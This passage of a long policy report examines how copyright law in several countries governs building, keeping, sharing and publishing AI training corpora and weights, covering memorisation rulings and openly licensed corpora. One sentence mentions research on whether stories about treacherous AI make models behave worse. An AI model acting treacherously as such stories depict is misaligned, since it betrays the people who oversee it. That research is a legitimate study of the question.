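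Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would let research and educational institutions, museums, archives and libraries mine works they had lawfully accessed, without permission or payment, if they had no commercial purpose. Institutions linked to or controlled by a company that supplies AI systems would not qualify. Other developers would have to pay, and rightholders could prohibit the use of their works. These rules resemble Article 3 of the EU directive combined with a right to remuneration, and they address data laundering in a similar way, by excluding institutions according to who controls them.

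### The creators' case

Creators who oppose open exceptions mainly object to losing control of their work and payment for it. The Indian committee rejected a general exception because it would leave creators with no way to seek compensation. It also rejected an opt-out, partly because small creators may not know about it or be able to enforce it. Freelance writers in Europe already have this problem with robots.txt.

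Singapore's rules leave rightholders even fewer choices, since they must either put their work behind a paywall or let anyone train on it. Oh Pin-Ping, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told the Straits Times that owners who put their works "behind lock and key" would "lose eyeballs". Even Google, which gains from permissive rules, thinks people should be able to opt out easily. In *Singapore's New Copyright Act Three Years On*, Stephens sides with rightholders and objects to a further "loophole" for users who did not know they were copying from an infringing source. That objection is weaker against someone running a crawler, who cannot check who owns every page, than against someone who downloads a well-known collection of pirated books.

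If an open exception leads publishers to put more text behind paywalls, a company can buy subscriptions, but a nonprofit may lose pages it could previously read for free. The consultation paper presents charging for access as a way for copyright owners to earn money from AI training, so more paywalls would be an intended result of the policy.

A rule that requires permission has the opposite weakness, because large companies can negotiate licences with major publishers and small research groups usually cannot. According to Chee, Oh thought AI companies would be less interested in licences from individual creators, who could instead pool their works and license them through a collective body. Such a body could also help research groups, but only if they could afford its licences.

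The proposals in India and Brazil show that paying creators need not stop independent research. A nonprofit that sells nothing would owe nothing under India's royalty on revenue, and Brazil's bill exempts qualifying research bodies altogether. Both proposals would help creators more than Japan's exception does, and would help the two-model study more than Australia's present law does. In September 2026, however, the United States urged its fellow G20 members, including India and Brazil, to allow AI training on creators' work, according to CNA's *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work* (2026).

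### The two-model study in four countries

| | Making the corpus and training | Pages whose owners object | Publishing the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed under Article 30-4 | Usable, except where the proviso applies | Possible for analysis, but risky if people can simply read the texts |
| Singapore | Allowed under section 244 | Usable with lawful access | Only to verify results or for related collaborative research |
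| Australia | Needs permission, unless a court accepts fair dealing | Same as other pages | Needs permission |
| India, current law | Needs permission, unless a court accepts fair dealing | Same as other pages | Needs permission |
| India, proposed licence | Allowed, with royalties only on commercial revenue | Usable with lawful access | Needs permission, as the licence is for training |

Japan is the best fit for the nonprofit, which would not have to show lawful access to each page and could give the corpus to another laboratory that wanted to repeat the experiment. Posting the corpus on an open website would be harder to justify, because visitors could read the articles for pleasure or information. Restricting downloads to people who agreed to use the texts only for analysis would be easier to defend.

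Singapore is nearly as good as Japan for training, and it has the advantage of voiding contract terms that ban computational data analysis. The nonprofit could send the corpus to a team checking its results there, but could not offer it to everyone for unrelated projects, which is how researchers have used the Pile.

In Australia the nonprofit would probably have to train on licensed text or move the work abroad. It would face the same problem in India today, but India would become one of the more attractive countries for the study if it enacted the committee's proposal.

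### Training abroad and publishing at home

A European or Australian team does not need to move abroad to use these exceptions, but the location of the copying matters. Section 244 applies to "a person" and does not require that person to live in Singapore, and cloud companies rent out machines in both Singapore and Japan. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that Singapore's exception applies only to acts performed there, so the team would have to download, clean and store the corpus on machines in Singapore, and train the models there too.

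The team would most easily lose this protection by bringing the text home, because its home country's law governs any copy made there, even if Singaporean law allows a colleague to send the text for collaborative research. The team could avoid this by running its checks on the Singaporean machines and taking home only measurements.

Copyright gives rightholders little basis for objecting to someone importing a model's weights if the weights contain no copies of the training texts, wherever the training took place. The best-known test case is *Getty Images v Stability AI* in England. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, outside the UK, so Getty relied on rules against importing and dealing in infringing copies. The High Court rejected the claim in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store Getty's images.

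The ruling is encouraging for teams that train abroad, but the Singapore Academy of Law points out that Getty did not allege that the weights contained its works, and that there was no evidence the model had memorised them. A week later, a Munich court found in *GEMA v OpenAI* that two of OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because very simple prompts produced substantial parts of them. If a German court found that the nonprofit's models also contained memorised text, copying the weights onto a server in Germany would copy that text too, and German law would govern the copy.

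Lawful training abroad would not necessarily be a defence. Under UK law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if it was made legally abroad. Australia's import rules contain a similar test. They apply to trade and to distribution on a scale that harms the copyright owner, so giving the weights away would not automatically avoid them. The importer must also have known, or had reason to know, of the infringement. This would be easier to prove if a rightholder had already shown the team a passage the model had memorised.

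The nonprofit could host the weights in Singapore for people to download. This would reduce the copying it does at home, but each person who downloaded a model containing protected text would make a copy governed by their own country's law. The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs probably does not apply to the two-model study, but training in Singapore might not exempt a larger project that wanted companies to use its models in Europe.

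## Keeping, sharing and publishing the corpus and the model

After training its two models, the nonprofit has terabytes of other people's text on disk, along with the weights and checkpoints. It may want to keep the corpus, give it to another team and publish the weights. An exception that allowed the training does not necessarily allow any of these.

Keeping the corpus lets the nonprofit answer later questions. If a critic suspects that the filter also removed a lot of ordinary chemistry, the team can count how much it removed. If the nonprofit shares the corpus, the critic can do the count independently. Published weights let other researchers repeat the tests and attack the models with new methods. But researchers can't establish from the weights alone that the missing documents caused the difference between the models, because the corpora might have differed in some other way that the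 nonprofit didn't notice.

### How long a team can keep the text

Article 3 lets a research organisation keep its copies for research and verification if it stores them securely, and sets no time limit. The directive's preamble lets member states add their own arrangements, such as appointing trusted bodies to hold the copies.

Under Article 4 the right to keep copies ends with the mining, and Germany's version explicitly requires their deletion afterwards. One developer whom Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed understood Article 4 to mean "no data retention after project ends". The directive allows slightly more than that, because it ties retention to the mining and not to a project or a grant. A team that later compares its models' output with the corpus is still analysing the text. But once the analysis is finished, a team that keeps the corpus only in case somebody questions the result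 has little to rely on, because Article 4 does not mention verification.

A research body that respects opt-outs out of caution should therefore avoid describing this as relying on Article 4. If it qualifies for Article 3, it can voluntarily leave out the opted-out pages and still keep the rest of the corpus for verification.

### Whether another team can do the verifying

Article 3 permits copying works and keeping the copies, but not making them available to the public. Scientists usually expect someone else to verify a result, so a right to keep a corpus for verification is much less useful if outsiders can't examine it. The preamble leaves peer review and joint research to the EU's older research exception, which suggests that the legislature did not intend Article 3 to cover them. That older exception is optional for member states.

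One of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees hoped the reference to verification would justify releasing data for replication, but lawyers called the argument "too weak". The lawyers were probably right about public releases.

Sending the corpus to a single laboratory may be easier to defend. Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) explains that the Court of Justice defines a public as an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. One named laboratory would hardly fit that definition, but it would still make a copy when it received the files. If it were also a research organisation, it could try to rely on Article 3 itself, but it would have to argue that it had lawful access to pages it had received from a colleague without visiting them itself.

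Section 60d of the German copyright act lets researchers with non-commercial purposes share their copies with a defined group of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who are checking the quality of the work. The researchers must end this access when the joint research or the check is over. In Germany, the nonprofit could therefore share its corpus with a named university team that wanted to test the filter, but it could not post the corpus online for anyone who might later want to check it.

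| | Keeping the corpus | Giving it to another team | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | For research, including verification, with appropriate security | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| EU, Article 4 | As long as mining requires | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Germany, section 60d | As under Article 3, but only for organisations, not individual researchers | Allowed for joint research or quality checks, until these end | Not allowed |
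| UK, section 29A | No stated time limit | Only with the copyright owner's permission | Not allowed |

Singapore's exception also allows sharing for verification and joint research. A European consortium can't rely on the German rule for all its members, because the rule covers only copies made in Germany. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that sharing is especially difficult in consortia that include companies.

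The HPLT project spent 6 million euros cleaning, deduplicating and refining text from Common Crawl to produce 50 terabytes of high-quality text in 200 languages. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, it is legally uncertain whether anyone can share the result, so researchers have to process crawl data separately. They pay for similar work again, and their models are harder to compare because each team cleans the text a little differently.

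Not all of that money was wasted, since the same study lists HPLT among the datasets that European developers typically use, and OpenEuroLLM, which shares some partners with HPLT, trains on it. The uncertainty mainly affects more cautious institutions. Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that university legal departments routinely advise laboratories against publishing full replication datasets.

An agreement with a collection's owner can avoid the problem for part of a corpus. Slovenia's National Library agreed to supply text for the GAMS language model on condition that it received the resulting datasets, so that it could offer them to other research projects.

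### The Pile and Books3

When EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020, it put the whole corpus online. One of its 22 sources, Books3, contained the text of almost 200,000 books and supplied about 12% of the training mix. The books came from Bibliotik, a site whose members shared pirated e-books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, had assembled Books3 to give people outside large companies the kind of book data that OpenAI had used but not released.

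In the summer of 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used takedown notices to get Books3 and copies of the Pile removed from the site that hosted them. Others then posted versions of the Pile without the disputed text.

The books' authors had good reason to object, since nobody had paid for or licensed the books. But companies had already used them by the time of the takedown, and it later emerged in lawsuits that Meta and Anthropic had both downloaded Books3. The takedown did more to hinder researchers studying models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia. With a version of the Pile that lacks Books3, a researcher can't look up which of those books a Pythia model had processed by a given checkpoint.

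### Publishing directions instead of text

Researchers who can't publish a corpus sometimes publish instructions for rebuilding it, as LAION did with its table of links. A list of links contains none of the works themselves, and the Court of Justice has held that linking to a page needs no permission if its owner has made it freely available. Linking to a pirated copy can infringe copyright if the person linking knew or should have known that the copy was unauthorised, so a team may have to remove links after a rightholder complains.

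The main weakness of links is that pages disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Other pages stay online but change, as newspapers correct articles and forum threads grow. The losses could also distort a replication of the two-model study, because hosts may take down dangerous documents sooner than harmless ones. If they do, a rebuilt version of the unfiltered corpus would become more like the filtered one over time, and the measured effect would be smaller.

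Links into Common Crawl's archive last longer than links to live pages because they point to saved copies. They exist only for pages that Common Crawl captured, and they depend on that one nonprofit keeping its archive complete. Publishers have asked it to remove their articles.

The nonprofit could publish a hash of every document, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one, so another team would be able to check that it had found exactly the right text. But nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, so once a page is gone, the second team can only use the hash to confirm that it doesn't have that page.

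The nonprofit could also publish the script that downloads, cleans and filters the pages. The script would still fail on missing pages, and its output can change with the version of the software it uses. For example, a newer version of the program that extracts text from web pages might keep a caption that the old one dropped, and the hash would no longer match. The second team also needs its own legal basis, because it makes all the copies itself. If it relies on Article 4, it must leave out pages whose owners have opted out since the original crawl, even if those pages are still online.

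The nonprofit could also leave the corpus where it is and let outsiders run their checks on its machines. This preserves the exact text, but the nonprofit then decides who gets access, and outside researchers depend on it much as they depend on AI companies. For this study, controlled access is also safer, because anyone who downloaded both corpora could compare them and extract the documents the nonprofit considers hazardous.

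### How a model memorises text

Withholding the corpus does not remove every copyright problem from the weights, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The probability that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. For a passage of 50 tokens, which is about two sentences, small differences in these probabilities have a very large effect:

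| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About a quadrillion |
| 0.9 | 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 | About 190 |
| 0.99 | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6 | Fewer than 2 |

In the first case, the model will in practice never produce the passage, while in the last, few people would hesitate to call it memorised. The cases in between are the hardest to settle legally. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information is a copy of a work if it might or might not produce something similar to that work.

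Memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of times a passage appears in the corpus. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers estimated in 2022 that GPT-J, an EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. The nonprofit's models are slightly larger, so it should expect some memorisation too.

Researchers have extracted long passages of training data from several models, which shows that models can memorise it. Removing duplicates from a corpus reduces memorisation, though nobody can yet guarantee that a model trained on web text has memorised nothing. One consortium was too pessimistic when it told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that it assumed there was no definitive technical answer to whether models memorise training data, and no way to reduce it.

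A model can't hold its whole corpus. At about four bytes per token, 550 billion tokens take up 2.2 terabytes, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, or about 0.6% as much. That is still enough room for many individual passages.

### Munich

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, based its case against OpenAI on the lyrics of nine songs. According to PwC's *LG München*, the Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' output and ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were too long and complex. It concluded that the models' parameters embodied the lyrics in a reproducible form and therefore counted as copies.

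The court accepted that preparing the training data was text and data mining, but did not accept that the exceptions covered memorisation in the finished model. According to a summary by the German law professor Förster (2026), neither section 60d nor the general exception covers such memorisation. If so, the nonprofit could not defend memorised text by proving it was a research organisation. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges thought the point too clear to need a referral to the Court of Justice.

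Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, argues the opposite, that a model "does not contain any copies as such". Guadamuz compares training to reading a book in one country before reciting it in another. The recital may infringe copyright, but it is a separate act from the reading. The comparison works well for most of what a model learns, but is less convincing for a lyric that the model reproduces almost every time, because weights, unlike a reader's memory, are a file that people can duplicate and share. EU law defines reproduction as copying "in any form", which seems broad enough to include text encoded as probabilities. Whether it does is one of the main questions in Okoń's critical analysis of the ruling, *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*.

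The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, and the model had produced recognisable versions of their melodies. Suno argued that the model's parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data. According to Conventus Law, the court replied that GEMA claimed only that the parameters held these six works. The court also said that a copy need not be exact, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards detail.

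GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court did not regard this as steering the model, because repeating an identical prompt does not change the probabilities. It held that one matching output per song was enough. Under this approach, a passage like the one in the middle row of the table could count as a copy.

The *Suno* court also said, much more broadly, that the TDM exception does not cover training on protected works at all if current technology cannot prevent memorisation. Nearly every large model memorises something, so this would remove most of the effect of the court's own holding that the exception applies to training in principle. The statement also conflicts with Szpunar's later opinion that the exception generally permits training.

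Neither judgment is final. An appeal in the OpenAI case was pending in April 2026, according to Förster, and Suno can appeal as well.

### London

The High Court's ruling against Getty conflicts less with the Munich decisions than it seems to, because Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty argued the model was an infringing copy even if it stored no copies, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright.

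This argument became central after Getty dropped its main claim, about training, during the trial, as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the import rules. But Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that an infringing copy must be or contain a reproduction of the work, so the developer's copying while creating the model was not enough.

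A British court could therefore follow the *Getty* ruling and still find that a language model infringed copyright, if someone proved that the model had memorised a text. Smith also gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Smith said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software in general.

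### Brussels, Luxembourg and the United States

The Court of Justice could settle the status of trained models for the EU, but it may not do so in *Like Company v Google*. Advocate General Szpunar discusses the trained model separately from the training process, but only in the part of his opinion that answers the hypothetical training questions. The Court's press release on the opinion does not mention the model's status.

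At the hearing, Szpunar suggested that a court might need to consider everything from training to output together when deciding where the damage occurred. Guadamuz feared this would lead courts to treat weights as copies simply because the developer had copied works during training. Szpunar's written opinion analyses training and chatbot answers separately, which should reduce that concern. The judgment should follow about six months after the opinion, according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). Philipp Hacker, writing in Verfassungsblog, called the argument that a model can be a copy reasonable, but predicted the Court would be able to avoid it.

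American courts have not decided the question either. Some early plaintiffs argued that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data, but judges generally rejected this. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients in July 2026.

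The functional test would probably protect the nonprofit against a claim over a passage that appeared once in 190 attempts. The Munich court might not, so hosting the same weights could be lawful in Virginia but unlawful in Munich.

### What this means for open weights

Once people have downloaded its models, the nonprofit can neither filter their outputs nor recall the files if a court later finds a memorised article in them. Open weights also make memorisation easier to prove, because a rightholder can directly calculate how likely the model is to produce a passage instead of entering the same prompt 176 times.

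Publishing the weights could also raise a separate claim in Germany, because the Munich court held that Suno had communicated the songs to the public by offering its model. That finding is harder to apply to the nonprofit, because the court relied partly on Suno's control over its online service and on how readily open-ended prompts produced the songs. A nonprofit that only publishes files can't control how people prompt the model, but it deliberately gives the public a file that, on the court's view of memorisation, may contain protected works.

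A successful appeal by Getty could affect open models more than closed ones. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad. If Getty won, Stability could presumably keep serving British users through a website but might have to stop offering the download. Researchers who need to inspect or modify the model would then lose access to the weights.

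Unlike Stability, the nonprofit could argue in its defence that section 29A would have permitted the training in the UK, because its research is non-commercial.

Besides removing duplicates, the nonprofit can reduce its risk by testing the models before release. It would give each model the beginning of a passage from the corpus and calculate the probability of the rest. A corpus of 550 billion tokens contains about 11 billion passages of 50 tokens, so the team could test only a sample, starting with texts that appear many times. It should also test the checkpoints it plans to publish, because a model may memorise a passage early and lose it later in training. These tests require the corpus, so a team that had deleted its copies to comply with Article 4 could not run them again if a publisher complained two years later.

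### Research on memorisation

Researchers who study memorisation need a model's weights, to calculate how probable a passage is, and its training text, to know which passages to test. Copyright makes both difficult to publish. In 2025 a team that included Lemley and Cooper tested open-weight models on books from Books3, the pirated collection that the Rights Alliance had removed from its host two years earlier. The team found that the models had not memorised most of the books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely.

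Rightholders also benefit from this research, since it can show whether a model contains their work. It would be strange if copyright law allowed only the companies that trained the models to do it.

Some experiments create memorisation on purpose. For example, a team might put a passage into one corpus once and into another a hundred times to measure the effect of repetition. If the passage is a protected song lyric, then on the Munich court's reasoning the team has made a copy that the mining exceptions do not cover. A German team might still be able to rely on section 60c, a separate exception for non-commercial research. It allows people to copy up to 75% of a work for their own research and to use short works in full. But it allows sharing only with a defined group or with individual reviewers, so the team could not rely on it to publish the weights.

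The team could instead use passages it had written, or poems that are out of copyright, and then publish everything. Such an experiment can measure how repetition affects memorisation, but it can't show whether a model already in use contains a particular living songwriter's lyrics.

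## Whether openly licensed text can replace copyrighted text

A research group could avoid most of these problems by training only on text that anyone may copy. It would need neither a copyright exception nor a fair use defence, and it could publish its corpus, which the EU and UK exceptions do not allow. But very little of the web is available on these terms, and licence labels are sometimes wrong.

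### Which text is open

Text is in the public domain if its copyright has expired, if it never qualified for copyright, or if the owner has given up all rights. Openly licensed text is still in copyright, but its owner lets everyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The CC BY licence requires only credit. CC BY-SA adds a share-alike condition, so anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence. Licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions do not count as open.

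The public domain varies by country. US copyright in older books usually lasts 95 years from publication, while EU copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. A French novel from 1925 whose author died in 1970 is therefore free to copy in the United States but stays in copyright in France until the end of 2040.

False licence labels are a bigger problem. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes "license laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant. Such a licence gives no permission, even to a team that relied on it in good faith. Kandpal and colleagues left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because they did not trust the licence information. Two other open corpora, Common Corpus and the Dutch GPT-NL corpus, use both sources.

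A collection can also have an open licence that doesn't cover the text in it. The open licence on FineWeb, a large web corpus, covers only the collection and not the pages. Searching pages for licence notices also produces many errors, because a notice may apply only to a photograph. Kandpal and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest web domains their search had found, and could confirm that all the text was openly licensed on only 537 of them.

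Strict licence rules can exclude a lot of useful text. For *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the developer accepted only 1,431 of 2,657 medical articles for fine-tuning the public model. The developer fine-tuned a second model on all the articles but kept it private, because they considered it legally unsettled whether its weights could be released under an open licence.

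Experts disagree about whether share-alike terms extend to models trained on the text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) excluded all CC BY-SA text, including Wikipedia, because a court might treat a model as an adaptation of its training data. Anyone distributing the model might then have to use the same licence, which is awkward for a commercial product. The project's representative told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that nobody was likely to object to using Wikipedia and that losing it significantly weakened the dataset. Paul Keller argues in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) that share-alike terms almost certainly do not apply to a model's weights. The nonprofit in the two-model study has less reason to worry, because it sells nothing and could release its models under a share-alike licence if it had to.

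### The Common Pile

EleutherAI and its partners spent two years on the Common Pile, the successor to the Pile, according to EleutherAI's announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*. The dataset draws on 30 sources and contains 7.6 terabytes of text, but code and patents make up about three-quarters of that. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes, of which only 58 gigabytes, or 3%, came from openly licensed pages in Common Crawl. The separate collection of news sites came to about 0.3 gigabytes.

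The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. To reach the first total, it used many of the better sources six times. For the second it simply ran through the same mixture again. The team compared the models with others of about the same size on eleven tests, two of which measure coding:

| Model | Training tokens | Average, all tests | Average without coding | HellaSwag |
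|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 |

The Comma models beat Meta's Llama models overall only because they are better at coding. Without the coding tests, they are 1.0 and 1.5 points behind. Their clearest weakness is on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday situation is likely to continue. Kandpal and colleagues point out that it helps on this test to have knowledge from personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages, which are scarce in the Common Pile.

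Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023. Qwen3, from April 2025, performs far better than Comma, and newer models have widened the gap. But Qwen3 was trained on at least 18 times as many tokens as Comma, so its lead is weak evidence of how open licences affect performance.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the data, because Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8, against 39.6 for the old Pile and 43.7 for FineWeb. It matched FineWeb on tests of school science and academic knowledge, and scored lower mainly on tests of common sense. For a research group, a three-point loss is small compared with the benefit of having a corpus it can publish.

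Other researchers have already used the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on it, for use in a method that keeps a riskier model's predictions close to those of one trained on permissively licensed data. However, Comma's model card, *Comma v0.1-2T*, states that there is no guarantee that every text was openly licensed.

### Other open corpora

Common Corpus, compiled by the French company Pleias, is larger in tokens and covers many more languages. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) put it at about 2 trillion tokens, most of them in the public domain. Much of it is government documents and old books and newspapers, some from the eighteenth century. It shares less than 2% of its pages with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, so it is almost a different kind of text.

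Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and found them comparable to existing multilingual models of their size. In the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, however, training on Common Corpus produced a score of 37.6, well below the score for the Common Pile. The tests were in English, which probably put the multilingual corpus at a disadvantage.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) reports better results, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu after 300 billion tokens. But its corpus also includes synthetic text, instruction and reasoning examples, and sources usable in the EU only under the mining exceptions, so the result is weak evidence about openly licensed text alone.

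### Paying for text with GPT-NL

The Dutch project GPT-NL adds licensed text to an open corpus. TNO, a public research organisation, runs the project with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. The open part contains 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English tokens, 48 billion German and Danish tokens and 232 billion tokens of code. Van Oort and colleagues checked the largest domains by hand to be certain of the licence on every web page. They began with about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages with Creative Commons notices and kept only 37 million words.

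Publishers and other partners supplied about 25 billion more Dutch tokens. TNO announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that members of the national publishers' association would contribute articles from over 30 news titles. Paying for all this text in advance would have cost millions of euros, which the project could not afford. It instead promised contributors half of the net revenue from licensing the model, divided according to how much text each supplied and how much of it the project used.

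According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, GPT-NL had a budget of €13.5 million and a team of about 25. Publishers can withdraw their text, but the team cannot retrain the model each time one does, so it keeps paying those publishers until it releases a new version.

Negotiation takes time even when it involves no payment. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that the Slovenian project GAMS took two years to reach its agreement with the National Library, and that Poland's PLLuM had a dedicated team to approach publishers and negotiate contracts. Access can also end. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) cites a notice that the licence for full texts in a Finnish news archive ended in February 2025. A researcher who wanted to repeat an experiment based on that archive would need a new agreement.

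GPT-NL's early results are poor. Keller compared it with the smaller of the two Apertus models, which were trained on web text with opted-out pages removed. Apertus scored higher on all four Dutch benchmarks, and GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge. Keller acknowledges that the comparison was not controlled, because GPT-NL was tested before its final training and Apertus had far more text. But GPT-NL had less text largely because its developers chose not to use text that the copyright exceptions allow. Keller wants a levy on commercial AI to replace licensing deals like GPT-NL's and so has reason to stress their weaknesses, though the figures support the criticism.

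The deal would not suit the two-model study even if GPT-NL performed better. The deal depends on selling the model, and the project provides its weights only on request and publishes only metadata about the licensed text. A nonprofit that gives its models away has no revenue to share with publishers, so it would have to pay them a fee or find some willing to donate text. The publishers would also have to let the nonprofit publish their articles in the corpus.

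### Text written by other models

A team can also generate its training corpus with an existing model. Pleias and its academic partners did this in *It's All Training* (2026), starting from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned one model to write questions about each passage and another to write reasoning and answers. Together with some further exercises, this text makes up SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens.

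A model with about 600 million parameters, trained only on SYNTH, came within 4.7 points of the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, with less than a hundredth as many training tokens. Otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs scored 11 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model, even after extra training in answering questions. Part of this advantage may come from SYNTH's format, which is largely questions and answers.

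The SYNTH models contain little information beyond their sources. The largest declined to answer questions about 67% of subjects outside the chosen articles, compared with 7% for a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token. A researcher can control precisely what such a model learns, but it is a poor substitute for a model trained on the web.

A team that trains on synthetic text doesn't have to copy web pages itself, but the model that generates the text was trained on copied web pages. In SYNTH, a version of Google's Gemma 3 generates the questions, and a model trained on the output of an unnamed frontier model generates the reasoning. If a generator reproduces a copyrighted passage, the synthetic corpus contains a copy of it. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text generated by language models because it is unsettled whether people can choose any licence for the output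 of a model trained on unlicensed text.

Contracts add another difficulty. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish model, notes that the model's generated training data remains subject to the terms of the companies whose models wrote it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, used only open-weight models to write its training replies, but an audit still found frontier-model text in two places. One public dataset it used had an open-source licence, although the original data was for non-commercial use only. A company's terms normally bind only people who have agreed to them, so someone who downloads a finished dataset may have more freedom than its maker, provided the dataset's own licence is valid.

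Van Oort and colleagues allow synthetic text only when they can trace its facts to a lawful source. For example, they turned entries from the public database Wikidata into Dutch sentences and used Microsoft's Phi-4 to improve the wording. This makes the source of the facts clear, but not how Microsoft obtained the text it used to train Phi-4.

A synthetic corpus would also create a scientific problem for the two-model study. Many models would refuse to write the hazardous documents that the unfiltered corpus needs. A model that did write them might also introduce hazardous facts into the filtered corpus. The nonprofit would again depend on a company's model, and it could not check that model's training data.

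### Using open text for safety research

The Common Pile is a better choice for the two-model study. The experiment measures the difference between two models, so both can be weaker than a web-trained model without spoiling the comparison. The corpus's largest collection of papers includes about 2.4 million on medicine, 1.5 million on biology and 400,000 on chemistry, with some papers counted under several subjects. An unfiltered model should learn enough from these about a hazardous scientific subject for the filter's effect to show.

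At about four bytes per token, the filtered corpus contains roughly 460 billion tokens, close to the 550 billion used in *Deep Ignorance*. The nonprofit would need to repeat some text, but much less than the Comma team did. It could then publish both corpora without relying on any exception, as long as the licences were genuine and it credited the authors. Another laboratory could rerun the experiment on the same text, which a list of links cannot ensure. Publishing the hazardous documents together would still be dangerous.

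The results might not apply fully to models trained on the web. Scientific papers describe hazardous procedures in standard terms that a filter can find, while a forum post may describe the same procedure in slang. The filter might also remove a larger share of a corpus with so many papers, including more harmless science. The nonprofit could check this by training a smaller pair of models on web text. If filtering had a similar effect on both pairs, other researchers could use the open version with more confidence. But training the smaller pair would still require an exception or a fair use defence.

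Open text is a much poorer substitute when the research is about the web. *Alignment Pretraining* examined whether discussion of dangerous AI makes models behave worse. A team could add synthetic stories about treacherous AI to the Common Pile and measure their effect, but it could not measure how much the web's news, blogs and fiction contribute, because the corpus contains so little of them. It also contains too few recent novels for studying how models memorise them.

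In a US fair use case, a publisher could cite the Comma models as evidence that a researcher had an alternative to copying its articles. A researcher studying what models learn from newspapers could point out that no openly licensed corpus contains enough newspaper text.

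## How much copyright law decides compared with money and computing power

The argument that copyright law pushes independent researchers towards depending on AI companies has three premises:

1. Some safety research requires control of a model's pretraining corpus.
2. Pretraining of this kind requires protected text.
3. The legal risk of copying that text weighs more heavily on independents than on companies.

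*Deep Ignorance* supports the first premise. The second is true of research about the web, although the Common Pile could replace protected text in some experiments. The third is the most doubtful. Even if it is true, copyright law makes a difference only to groups that could afford the computing power and staff to train a model. Other groups would depend on other people's models under any copyright law.

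### The computing bill

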